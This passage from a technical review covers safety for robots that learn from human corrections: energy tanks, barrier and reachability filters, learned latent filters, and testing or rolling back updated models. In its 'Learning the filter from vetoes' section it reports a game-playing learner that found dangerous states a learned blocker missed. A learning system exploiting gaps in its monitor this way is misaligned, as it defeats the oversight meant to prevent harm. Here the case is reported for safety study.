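Knauer and colleagues' 2025 system treats any force above 20 newtons as a correction, so a bearing ring that jams in its holder could also register as one. In *Interactive Learning via Physical Human Feedback using Uncertainty-Aware Energy Tanks* (2026), Fiorini, Knauer and colleagues measure energy instead. Because power is force times velocity, a jammed ring pressing on a motionless arm supplies no energy, while a person supplies energy for as long as the arm moves with her push.

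Their controller has six tanks, three for the directions of movement and three for rotation. Each tank's energy E changes at the rate

dE/dt = (1 − h) × (F·v − P)

where F and v are the outside force and the velocity in that direction, and P is the drain rate. The interaction ratio h is 0 until the tank reaches a trigger level, and then rises towards 1 as the tank fills. The controller multiplies the stiffness in that direction by (1 − h). When h reaches 0.8, the robot stores a via-point for that direction alone.

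In the ring test, a full tank held 0.40 joules and the trigger level for movement was 0.36 joules. Without the drain, a steady push of 18 newtons would reach that level after 2 cm.

The drain rate rises with how much the demonstrations differed, from 0.01 watts where they agreed closely to 0.8 watts where they varied most. If a push ends at h = 0.8, full stiffness returns after 6.4 seconds at the lowest drain rate and after 0.08 seconds at the highest. This gives the operator more time for precise work. In the cup task, she would get this extra time at the old shelf height, where Lee and Ott's tube leaves her the least room. At the highest drain rate, however, the tank fills only if an 18-newton push moves the arm faster than 4.4 cm per second.

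These tanks only detect pushes and do not limit the energy the controller uses. Fiorini and colleagues do not prove that their stiffness changes keep the arm passive. If a tank drains while the arm is still off its path, restoring the stiffness adds energy, as in the earlier calculation.

In the test, the robot learned from three demonstrations to take a ring from a box and insert it into a measuring station. The researchers put boxes in its way and moved the station by a few centimetres. A person pushed the arm clear of the boxes and guided the ring to the station's new position, and the updated path included both corrections. Around one axis of rotation, normal contact early in the run produced a larger load than the person's later correction, so any threshold low enough to detect the correction would also have reacted to normal contact.

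The researchers also tried a small, fixed drain rate. It worked for adjusting the insertion, but after the push around the boxes the tanks emptied so slowly that the arm was still too soft to pick up the ring. A fixed rate in between might have worked for both parts.

### Misread forces

Fiorini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails with springy objects. An object that springs back after contact pushes the arm and supplies energy, as a person would. If the cup arm presses into a foam mat and the mat expands again, the controller may soften the arm and store a correction that nobody made.

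The opposite mistake is to treat a person as part of the surroundings. If the detector misses an operator's slow push, the arm will be hard to move, but she can push faster. A hand caught between the gripper and the shelf is more dangerous. The person presses back hard, but the arm does not move, so the power is zero and the tanks stay empty. The detector therefore cannot distinguish the trapped hand from a jammed ring. A force threshold would react to both, which is a good reason to keep one despite the false alarms it causes.

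### Turning off the anomaly detector

A person's push can also look like a fault. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) describes a robot that learns contact tasks, such as grasping and locking a box, from as few as three demonstrations. For each gripper position, the system predicts the velocity and contact force, and how much each normally varies. If several readings in a row deviate more than any in the training data, it reports an anomaly, and the robot switches to a recovery movement or asks for a new demonstration.

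While a user supervises and refines a skill, the system turns off the software that detects unexpected forces, because her pushes would set off false alarms. If the gripper catches on the edge of the box while she is pushing elsewhere on the arm, she has to notice it and stop the robot herself.

The system also switches to this supervised phase when the gripper is too far from the training data for the detector to be reliable, so the detector is off where the robot has the least experience. The system then retrains the detector on recordings from the supervised phase. Because the detector's threshold is the largest deviation in its training data, one unnoticed jolt in those recordings can raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive in later runs.

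With a separate interaction ratio for each direction, as in the ring test, the detector might be able to ignore only the directions in which a person is pushing and keep checking the rest.

### How switching can make a stable arm unstable

Repeatedly switching between two controllers can make the arm swing more and more widely, even if each controller is stable by itself. In *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) study arms that follow several controllers at once, each with its own spring and a weight that changes over time. They show that changing a controller's weight is equivalent to changing its stiffness, so changing the weight can add energy just as changing the stiffness can.

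Suppose a robot arm switches between two controllers, one with a stiffness of 100 N/m and the other 400 N/m, and damping removes half of the energy in each swing. The swings die out under either controller alone. But they grow if the stiff controller takes over whenever the arm is farthest from its target and the soft one takes over whenever the arm passes through the target. Each switch to the stiff controller multiplies the spring energy by four, and damping then removes half, so the energy doubles with every swing. A 4 cm swing grows to 16 cm after four swings.

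A push detector can produce this pattern if it softens the arm while an operator pushes it away and stiffens it as soon as she stops. One such cycle is usually harmless, but repeated cycles can be dangerous, for example if the operator and the arm keep reacting to each other.

Mühlbauer and colleagues prevent this without storing energy in a tank. Their controller lets the stiffness rise only as fast as the energy available at that moment allows, and that energy comes mainly from a person moving the arm. In the basic version, the arm can't stiffen against someone who holds it still near a fixed target. An arm working alone may stay softer than its designers intended, so the researchers also offer a small starting budget of energy for such robots.

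### Jumps at handover

In teleoperation, the operator moves a hand controller and the robot copies the movement at a distance. The positions of the controller and the robot rarely match when she takes over. Many systems link the two with a virtual spring, which pulls on both as soon as it is switched on. In a test of the needle robot by Ferraguti and colleagues, the mismatch was about 8 cm. A direct switch would have produced a sudden force of about 4 newtons with their 50 N/m spring, or 48 newtons with a 600 N/m spring. Either force could be dangerous with a needle inside a patient.

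The system could align the hand controller with the robot first, but the surgeon would have to wait during an emergency. It could instead treat the mismatch as the spring's resting length, so that the force starts at zero. The surgeon would then have to allow for the offset throughout the operation, and the forces she felt would be misleading. *Hand-in-the-Loop* uses a similar idea, passing on only the operator's movement since takeover.

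Ferraguti and colleagues instead shrink the resting length gradually, which pulls the surgeon's hand towards the matching position. The robot receives no force until the gap is below 1 cm, and the full force only once the gap is below 5 mm. Changing the resting length can add energy, so both sides have energy tanks. In a test on an artificial abdomen, the handover caused no jumps or oscillations.

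The robot does not follow the surgeon until their positions match. This is acceptable for a stationary needle, but the cup arm would have to stop before it reached the shelf edge. An empty energy tank also cuts the connection, so a person could take over and find the robot unresponsive. To prevent this, the two tanks share energy, and the system can add damping to refill them.

### What a passive robot can still do

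A passive robot can still carry a cup to the wrong shelf. It can also pinch a hand with 40 newtons, because a force without movement transfers no energy. If the gripper drops a 1 kg load from 1 metre, the fall releases about 10 joules that never passed through the energy tank.

The energy tank can hold enough energy to cause harm. Califano and colleagues warn that a robot may release a large amount of energy in a short time and still be passive. Ferraguti and colleagues' tanks held between about 14 and 20 joules during teleoperation, and 14 joules is enough to accelerate a 5 kg arm to 2.4 m/s. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) concludes that, with a naive tank design, stability does not guarantee safety.

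The planned movement can add energy too. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) describes how energy can build up when something blocks a robot following a path. If the shelf stops the cup arm while its target moves on at 10 cm per second, the spring is stretched by 20 cm after two seconds. At 600 N/m, the arm then presses on the shelf with 120 newtons and the spring stores 12 joules. This does not violate the passivity condition of Ferraguti and colleagues. That condition uses speed relative to the planned movement, so those 12 joules count as energy from the shelf. With a separate force limit, such as the one in the wiping robot, the controller would lower the stiffness.

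Ferraguti and colleagues call stability a prerequisite for safety and say that other measures have to monitor the task. Califano and colleagues go further and reject the common claim that safety requires passivity. Some safety routines break passivity themselves, and engineers then add an energy tank to restore it. If the tank is empty when the robot has to pull away from a trapped hand, it could block the movement that would free the person. Keeping the arm away from people and shelves requires collision constraints, which tracking energy does not provide.

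## What stops a partly corrected model from acting dangerously?

To keep the arm away from people and shelves, engineers put a safety filter between the task model and the motors to check each command and change it if necessary. In a system like TIDE, the three-billion-parameter model changes after every five successful runs, which is too often to prove each new version safe. If the filter makes every command it receives safe, its proof doesn't need to cover the model and still holds after a careless correction has damaged it.

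*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, a fallback controller that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes effect.

### Stops and speed limits

In an emergency stop, the monitor is a person or a sensor and the fallback is the brakes. The stop only helps if the arm has enough room to brake. An arm moving at speed v and decelerating at b m/s² needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose the cup arm has to brake gently to avoid spilling, so b is 0.5 m/s². At 0.25 m/s it needs 6.25 cm, so a stop that begins 5 cm from the shelf edge comes too late. At 0.10 m/s it needs only 1 cm.

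*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before any contact with a person could happen. Power and force limiting allows contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy stays below a threshold for pain or injury. The paper uses thresholds of 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. For an arm with an apparent mass of 5 kg, these correspond to speeds of about 33, 7.5 and 2 cm per second.

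A fixed speed limit works with any task model, but it slows the robot down everywhere. An arm that always moved at 7.5 cm per second would take more than three times as long on each cup as one moving at 25 cm per second.

### A barrier in front of the shelf

A control barrier function limits the speed only near the hazard. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

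dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a rate constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the robot starts in the safe region and every command meets this condition, it never leaves that region.

Let h be the distance d from the cup to the shelf edge straight ahead. The distance shrinks at the approach speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. At 5 cm, with α = 2 per second, the highest permitted speed is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m/s. If the learned policy commands 0.25 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.10 m/s. At 2.5 cm the limit is 0.05 m/s. If the arm starts with the cup 5 cm from the edge and always moves at the limit, the cup is 0.7 cm away after one second and keeps getting closer without touching the edge.

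Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write the filter as a small optimisation problem. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's from all those that meet the condition. If the policy commands 0.25 m/s forwards and 0.10 m/s upwards, the filter reduces the forward part to 0.10 m/s and leaves the upward part unchanged, so the cup still rises.

With α = 5, the filter would let the arm approach at 0.25 m/s until it was 5 cm from the edge. But the arm would then have to slow down at 1.25 m/s², compared with only 0.5 m/s² for α = 2. The choice of h also matters, because the arm could never put a cup down if h measured the distance to the whole shelf.

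A filtered robot can also get stuck. If the policy commands only forward motion, the filter removes more and more of it as the arm nears the edge, until the arm is almost motionless. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a controller that would always reach its goal without the filter may, with it, come to rest in the wrong place, circle forever or drift away without limit. When the safe region has a hole in it, such as an obstacle in the middle of the room, there is at best one unwanted resting point, and any small disturbance frees the robot from it. In simulated obstacle-avoidance problems, tuning the controller and the filter together removed the resting points that trap the system. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network policy.

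### Keeping a way out

The barrier example assumes that the arm can change its speed at once. An arm that is already moving at 0.25 m/s and can only brake at 0.5 m/s² can't obey a limit of 0.10. Reachability analysis takes this into account by asking what the robot can still avoid. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define a safety value V for each state x as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

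Here g is the current safety margin and u is the action. V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If the cup arm can only brake, V is the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance. At 5 cm from the edge, V is −1.25 cm for an arm moving at 0.25 m/s and 4 cm for one moving at 0.10 m/s.

A "last-resort" filter doesn't change the policy's actions until V reaches zero, then switches to the fallback. This restricts the policy as little as possible, but computing V exactly is rarely practical. Seven joints have 14 positions and speeds in total, so even with only ten values for each, a program would have to compute V at 100 trillion points. Engineers can instead approximate V with a neural network, but without the proof of safety, or check one plan at a time.

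Before each short step, a predictive filter checks a single plan, in which the arm takes the step and then follows a backup, such as braking to a standstill. If the plan breaks no constraint, the arm takes the step and the new backup replaces the old one. Otherwise, the arm follows the last backup that passed the check. The arm therefore always has a checked backup, as long as it had one at the start.

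Römer and colleagues run this test with reachable sets. The program computes every place the arm could be, allowing for errors in following its path, and every place a person could be, given how fast people can move and how inaccurate and late the sensor readings can be. If the two sets never overlap, no collision is possible. Suppose people's hands move at up to 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to finish its step and stop. A hand 40 cm away could reach the arm in that time, so the arm has to brake.

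### What the guarantee needs

These proofs require a correct model of the robot's dynamics. If a heavy load halves the braking power, the robot will hit the shelf even when following the backup plan that passed the test.

The filter also needs an accurate position for the obstacle. If it uses the shelf height from last week's map, it computes distances to an edge 4 cm below the real one and allows the same low path that the uncorrected policy produces. Engineers can allow for small errors. If a reading of 5 cm may be off by 1 cm, the filter can use 4 cm and limit the speed to 0.08 m/s. This margin doesn't help if the sensors miss an obstacle entirely. Huang and colleagues find obstacles with a pretrained image-recognition network and a depth camera, so their guarantee depends on a learned part, although correcting the policy doesn't change that part.

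There must also be a safe action to choose, and an arm between the shelf and an approaching person may have none. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which tests filters on vision-language-action models, describes a barrier filter with a slack variable. The slack variable lets the program return an action even when none meets the barrier condition, but that action may be unsafe. A takeover can cause a similar problem if the operator lets go while the cup is already touching the edge, because the barrier guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside the safe region.

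Finally, a safety filter blocks only the hazards that someone has specified. For example, a collision filter will let the arm tip a full cup over a laptop. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that extends barrier filters on vision-language-action models from collisions to semantic constraints, which depend on what the objects are. Constraints learned from corrections can cover some of the hazards nobody specified, but only after the robot has learned them.

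### Learning the filter from vetoes

If nobody can write down the hazard, people can show it by stopping the robot. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on programs learning to play video games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked actions that would have led to a catastrophe, such as shooting the player's own defences in Space Invaders. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set its threshold so that it would err towards blocking harmless actions rather than missing dangerous ones. The blocker then took over supervision from the person.

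In Pong and Space Invaders, there were no catastrophes, and the programs still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the first blocker worked until the learner had played about 16 million frames, then failed. The learner had found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which let it repeat part of an easy level and collect more points. The blocker did not recognise this position because it looked different from the training examples. Deaths rose almost to the rate seen without supervision.

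The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. The learner had in effect been searching for dangerous actions that the blocker missed. A robot policy trained by reinforcement learning could do the same whenever a dangerous action also earns reward.

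Saunders and colleagues also tested penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. The learner never stopped causing catastrophes, because it gradually forgot how bad they were and had to cause more to relearn this. Even after mastering Pong, it sometimes gave a catastrophic action a probability as high as 0.3. A robot therefore still needs its filter after a week of good behavior.

Collecting vetoes takes more work as the learner improves. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame and saw one catastrophic action in every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took

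0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

A learner that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one about once every 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Operators correcting a robot that is nearly good enough have the same problem, because its mistakes are rare. They could collect examples faster by deliberately provoking mistakes, preferably in simulation.

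### Hazards that only a camera can show

A spill is easier to recognise in a picture than to describe as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentCBF, a filter for this kind of hazard, and tests it on a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. People label camera images as "spilled" or "not spilled". The program then learns a safety value like V by trying actions in runs simulated by a world model, a network that compresses images and predicts what will follow from each action. While the robot works, the filter rates thousands of possible actions in about 10 milliseconds and chooses one that is safe enough and close to the policy's own.

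Earlier filters of this kind used a classifier trained on the labels. Its output jumps from "safe" to "failed" at the boundary, so nearly all actions look equally good until the robot is close to failure. Nakamura and colleagues train the margin to change gradually. They also include imagined runs of the task policy in training, because a safety value learned only from cautious behaviour is inaccurate for the actions the filter has to judge.

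They ran 60 trials with each method.

| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Last-resort switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but did not raise the success rate. LatentCBF nudged the arm towards a grasp from which it could finish the task. Nakamura and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee, and the trials can't replace one. A filter that allowed a spill in one run out of 20 would have a 5% chance of completing 60 runs without a spill.

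A learned filter also weakens the argument for a separate layer, because its errors tend to occur in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is unreliable too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that world models can wrongly predict harmless outcomes there, causing the filter to miss even kinds of failure it was trained on. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds that optimistic predictions delay the intervention until it may be too late. It proposes comparing each prediction with what happened and judging actions more pessimistically when the errors grow. This method needs some errors to learn from, so it can't help the first time an outcome is much worse than predicted.

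Some hazards don't appear in camera images. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied cooking tasks in which an ordinary camera can't show how hot something is. Adding touch or heat sensors made the arm safer but also more cautious. Even if the sensors record the hazard, the model may lose it when compressing the data. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that the filter may then be unable to distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, so it has to treat them alike. For example, if it can't distinguish a full coffee cup from an empty one, the robot will either spill coffee or carry empty cups as carefully as full ones.

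LatentCBF's safety values may also become less accurate each time the robot loads a corrected checkpoint, because the filter was trained on runs of one fixed task policy. Engineers would have to retest the filter along with the policy.

### How a filter leads a policy astray

Even a filter that works perfectly can make the task fail. It can push the arm off its usual path and cause covariate shift, and the policy then makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made.

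Römer and colleagues measured the effect on a task in which an arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. With a barrier filter, which steered the arm around the person's hand, the arm completed the task in 43% of 30 runs. Their own filter, PACS, keeps the arm on the path the policy has planned and only slows or stops it. With PACS, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs. Without a filter, it succeeded in 77% but broke the safety rule in every run. PACS works because the policy receives only camera images and joint angles, with no information about speed, so slowing the arm does not give the policy unusual inputs.

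The researchers recorded no violations with PACS across three real tasks, including taking blocks from a person's hand. For feeding, they measured success using a printed face with a cut-out mouth, then tried the task with a real person.

PACS brakes the robot along its path, which is a good response to a hand that will soon move away. The raised shelf won't move, so PACS would stop the cup in front of the edge and keep it there. Römer and colleagues leave such fixed obstacles to future work.

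Huang and colleagues let the filter push the arm aside and prepare the policy for being pushed. In their method, InteR-VLA, demonstrators complete the task along different paths, such as curves to the left or right. In another version, they steer around real obstacles. Each policy trains on 200 demonstrations, so any gain comes from variety rather than extra data. The table shows how often an arm running the vision-language-action model π0.5 finished the task without a collision when an obstacle blocked the direct path.

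| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket | Close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs. A second model, GR00T N1.5, did better with ordinary demonstrations (40% on both tasks) and also improved with varied data, to between 70% and 90%. When the researchers removed the filter from the π0.5 policies trained on varied data for the sponge task, the share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 80% or 65%, depending on the data. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50% or 35%. The varied data taught the policy how to continue after a detour, but the robot still needed the filter to avoid collisions reliably.

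Corrections could supply some of this variety. If the filter stops the cup in front of the raised shelf and the operator lifts it over from there, the policy gets an example that starts where the filter stopped the cup.

### What an override hides from the learner

A filter can also interfere with learning. Suppose a policy being trained by reinforcement learning tries approach speeds of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40 m/s at 5 cm from the edge, and the filter changes all three to 0.10 m/s. The outcome is the same each time, so the policy can't learn that 0.40 was the worst choice. Cao and colleagues describe this problem for filters that replace an unsafe action with a fixed fallback.

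In their own method, AutoSafe, the fallback's influence grows gradually as the safety margin shrinks:

executed action = (1 − λ) · policy's action + λ · safe action

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary, where the fallback takes over completely. The exponent p determines how late the fallback comes in. With p = 2 and half the margin left, the fallback's weight λ is 0.27. If the safe action is to stand still, a command of 0.25 m/s becomes 0.18 m/s, and one of 0.40 m/s becomes 0.29 m/s. The outcomes now differ, so the learner can tell the commands apart.

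In a simulated quadrotor task, AutoSafe had no safety violations during training and scored 741 on average. A filter that switched abruptly to its fallback scored 18 and had 50 violations. On an easier task, regulating blood glucose, the abrupt filter did slightly better than AutoSafe. The gap was large when the task and the fallback called for different actions, as they do when a robot has to put a cup on a shelf that its fallback avoids. The researchers also used AutoSafe to train a real cart to balance a pole.

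AutoSafe requires a fallback designed from a model of the system, and such a model is much easier to obtain for a cart than for a hand holding a cup. Blending the policy's action with the fallback's can also cause a collision. If the policy steers left of a lamp and the fallback steers right, the average goes into the lamp. The switch at the boundary is still needed to prevent the collision.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) is more favourable to filters. It proves that a policy trained and run with a permissive enough filter eventually performs as well as the best safe policy. The theorem covers final performance but not how long learning takes, so it is consistent with the results of Cao and colleagues. A robot that has to learn from a few dozen corrected runs therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

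Imitation learning can use the filter's output to train the network. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) alternate a training step that copies the expert with several steps that move the network's actions towards what the filter would have allowed. In the cup example, the network would learn to command 0.10 m/s at 5 cm without the filter's correction. They tested the method on a simulated racing car, using a predictive filter whose backup plan was to steer to the middle of the track while braking.

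The policy trained by ordinary cloning left the track or spun too far in 15% of test runs. Cloning an expert whose actions the filter had corrected reduced the failure rate to 7% but made the laps slower. The new method reduced it to 1% at the same lap time as ordinary cloning, with no filter during the test. The paper's proof covers only the situations in the training data, and the racing task didn't meet the proof's conditions. The improvement came mainly from the data, because the safer policy visited more useful situations while the expert was labelling them. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter at run time as a fallback.

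Systems that learn from their own runs should therefore record both the policy's command and the filtered one. If the recording contains only the executed 0.10 m/s, nobody can see that the policy was still commanding 0.25 m/s.

### Should the filter also limit the operator?

During a takeover the motors follow the operator, who can also make mistakes. For example, her relaxed hand in the sensing glove would have made the robot drop its drill. A filter placed after the switch between human and robot control would check her commands as well as the robot's.

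Oh and colleagues tested such a filter with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove with a smooth filter, which made small, early changes to their steering and pedals, another with a last-resort filter based on the same learned safety value, and a third with no filter. Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without a filter, although the difference in collisions alone was not significant. The smooth filter was active 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the last-resort filter, but its changes were about 40% smaller on average. Drivers felt about as much in control with it as with no filter, while the last-resort filter reduced their sense of control. So operators may well accept a filter on their commands if it acts early and gently.

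The argument against filtering the operator's commands is that she sometimes has information that the filter lacks. If someone has removed a board above the shelf but the filter's map still includes it, she can see a free path that the filter blocks. She may also need to make contact that the filter blocks, for example to work a jammed cup loose or to pull the arm away from a trapped hand. Filtering also affects the training data. If she commands a 4 cm lift and the filter allows only 2 cm, the recording shows 2 cm as the expert's choice.

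When a person pushes the robot's arm directly, the safety filter controls only part of the motion. It can make the motors resist the push, but it can't cancel the force of the person's hand, so a safety guarantee that ignores that force no longer holds.

Whether the operator should be able to override a limit depends on what the limit assumes. Limits on speed, motor force and joint range don't depend on where the shelf is, so the filter can apply them to the operator too. Collision limits that come from a map or a camera can be wrong, so she should be able to override them deliberately, for example by holding down a second button while the arm moves slowly. At 7.5 cm per second, an arm with an apparent mass of 5 kg would stay at about the energy threshold that Römer and colleagues use for a clamped hand, but it would still need a force limit to keep it from squeezing.

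## When may an updated model control the robot?

A safety filter can slow the arm near the shelf whichever version of the task model is running, but it can't show that a new version places cups as well as the old one. Someone has to decide when the new version may take over and how much evidence to require first.

How soon an updated model may control the robot depends partly on the kind of task model. Nemec and colleagues' program uses a stored movement and changes its weights while the operator is still holding the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues' arm uses a cost function and can switch to a new path in the middle of a run. In both cases, the new model controls the motors almost at once and is tested only on the movement in progress. This is reasonable when an update changes a few numbers and the operator can feel the result and push back. It would be reckless with a large network, because training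 on a lift at one shelf can change what the arm does at another, where nobody is holding it.

Engineers can instead load updates between runs, so that the model never changes while the robot is halfway through putting a cup on the shelf. If the robot drops the cup, the recording shows which version was in control. Retraining offline, as Sirius does, gives engineers as much time as they want for testing. Until the update is loaded, the robot repeats mistakes that the operator has already corrected.

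### TIDE: a new version every five runs

TIDE, which Gu and colleagues published in October 2026, loads its updates between runs. Its policy plans 50 actions at a time, about 1.7 seconds of motion. The program cuts its recordings into sequences of that length and leaves out any in which both a human and the policy controlled the arm. It labels the rest "human" or "policy" according to who was in control, regardless of how well the arm performed. The network receives the label as an extra input during training. At run time it always receives the label "human", so that it moves the way the operators did.

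Under this rule, a takeover shorter than 1.7 seconds gives the network no human example. An operator who lifts the cup 4 cm in one quick movement would have to keep control a little longer for the network to learn from that correction.

Five-sixths of the training examples come from the current session and one-sixth from the old demonstrations. Within the session's data, the program balances human and policy sequences. In the screwdriver-bit task, corrections made up 3.69% of the motion but roughly 40% of the examples. The program takes one training step for every five recorded control frames. The 41 accepted runs therefore required about 7,800 steps, or 52 minutes of computing, and produced about eight checkpoints.

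At every handover, in either direction, the system deletes the actions still waiting in the queue, so that no outdated plan reaches the motors.

Gu and colleagues tested TIDE on four two-arm tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. Each method had 20 test runs per task without human help. TIDE made more progress on every task than either the starting policy or a policy trained on a matching amount of extra demonstrations.

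The source labels seem to matter, though the evidence is modest and comes from one task, the bit task. TIDE made 80.0% of the possible progress on it, compared with 65.0% without labels and 67.5% when it trained only on the human sequences from the session. The task has two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, so over 20 runs these figures mean 32, 26 and 27 milestones out of 40.

Loading updates early made little difference to the final result. The version that trained for the same number of steps, but only after all the corrections were in, tied with TIDE on the bit task. TIDE completed one more run on each towel task and two more on the chain task, a lead of 4 runs in 80. Early loading gives the operator a better robot during the session, but an operator who can wait an hour loses little by training afterwards and gains time to test the updated model.

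The paper describes no performance test before a new checkpoint takes control, so the first run with it is also its first test. The system keeps only runs that the operator confirms as successful. If a new checkpoint drops three cups in a row and she can't recover them, those runs never reach the training data. Gu and colleagues report a falling share of human control as a sign of lighter supervision, but that measure also omits the failed runs. They acknowledge that keeping only successes may bias the data, and they did not test whether the robot retains its skills over time.

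### How an update damages skills that worked

A network uses the same parameters for all its skills, so training it on new examples can overwrite old skills, which researchers call forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π0.5, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on five single-arm tasks, one after another, with 500 demonstrations of each. The scores below are out of 100 and include credit for partial progress.

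| Task, in training order | Trained on this task alone | After all five tasks | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang up a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |

The arm scored 0 on the cup task, which means it no longer even grasped the cup. The average score after all five tasks was 31.4 without replay and 97.2 with replay, which mixes some old recordings into the new training data.

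A robot can also lose abilities that its own tasks don't directly measure. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after a pretrained vision-language model was trained only on robot data, its score on a test of whether particular objects appear in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of general picture-and-question data did not prevent the decline.

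A session of corrections changes the model less than training on a new task does, so it may harm other tasks less. But corrections come from a narrow set of situations, and FlowDAgger's comparison showed that full retraining on one task can nearly wipe out performance on five others.

### Replaying old data and limiting the change

Replay works even with a small store of recordings. When Zhu and colleagues kept 2% of the old recordings, at most ten per task, earlier skills did not deteriorate on average. The share of old recordings in the training batches mattered more than the number kept. Performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21.1 points when that share was 5% and by 8.75 points when it was 10%. It rose by 1.5 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 50%, but at 50% the robot had more trouble learning the new task.

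*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. When training replayed a fifth of the old data, two large pretrained models forgot almost nothing. Without replay, their success on earlier tasks fell by about 70 and 75 percentage points in one set of tasks. Brief retraining restored the lost skills, so the networks had retained some of the knowledge. An engineer who notices the loss can therefore retrain the model, but until then the robot will fail more often at the earlier tasks.

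Replay protects only the skills in the stored recordings. TIDE's old demonstrations all come from the task it is currently learning. If the cup robot also loaded a dishwasher, replaying cup demonstrations would do little to protect that skill.

Another defence is to limit how far the update can change the model, for example by penalising changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. In the same simulations, this penalty reduced the loss for one model only from 70 to 61 points and didn't help the other.

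Limiting the robot's actions has worked better. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) tested small networks that add a learned correction to each action of a pretrained policy. Halving the size of the corrections reduced the harm they did and raised the success rate by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the training method. At a quarter of the size, two of the three versions did worse than with full corrections. A limit can also make a correction too small to work, as when the program halves a learned 4 cm lift and the cup still hits the shelf.

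The small networks responded to the camera images but hardly to the written instruction. Changing the instruction moved the success rate by at most 1.67 points. A correction learned for one job may therefore also affect another job that looks the same.

### Going back, and trying without control

An engineer who keeps the previous checkpoint can reload it if the new one does badly, but the checkpoint alone may not be enough. A policy outputs numbers on a fixed scale, and a separate table, calculated from recordings, converts them into joint movements. If the new data changes that table, the old network will make different movements. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they used one table for all tasks. A rollback should also restore the old table and any safety filter trained on the old policy's runs.

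The engineer also needs a rule for when to return to the old version. Suppose the old version fails in 5% of runs, and the rule is to return to it if the new one fails three times in its first ten runs. If the new version also fails in 5% of runs, the rule rejects it by chance about 1% of the time. If the new version fails in 30% of runs, the rule rejects it 62% of the time, but only after it has dropped at least three cups. The old version still hits the raised shelf, so the operator has to correct it or keep the robot away from that shelf.

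Testing the new version without giving it control puts fewer cups at risk. The old version moves the arm while the new one receives the same camera images and computes commands that never reach the motors. A program records where their commands differ. If the new version would have released a cup 4 cm too high at a shelf that nobody moved, an engineer can see the error before that version controls the arm.

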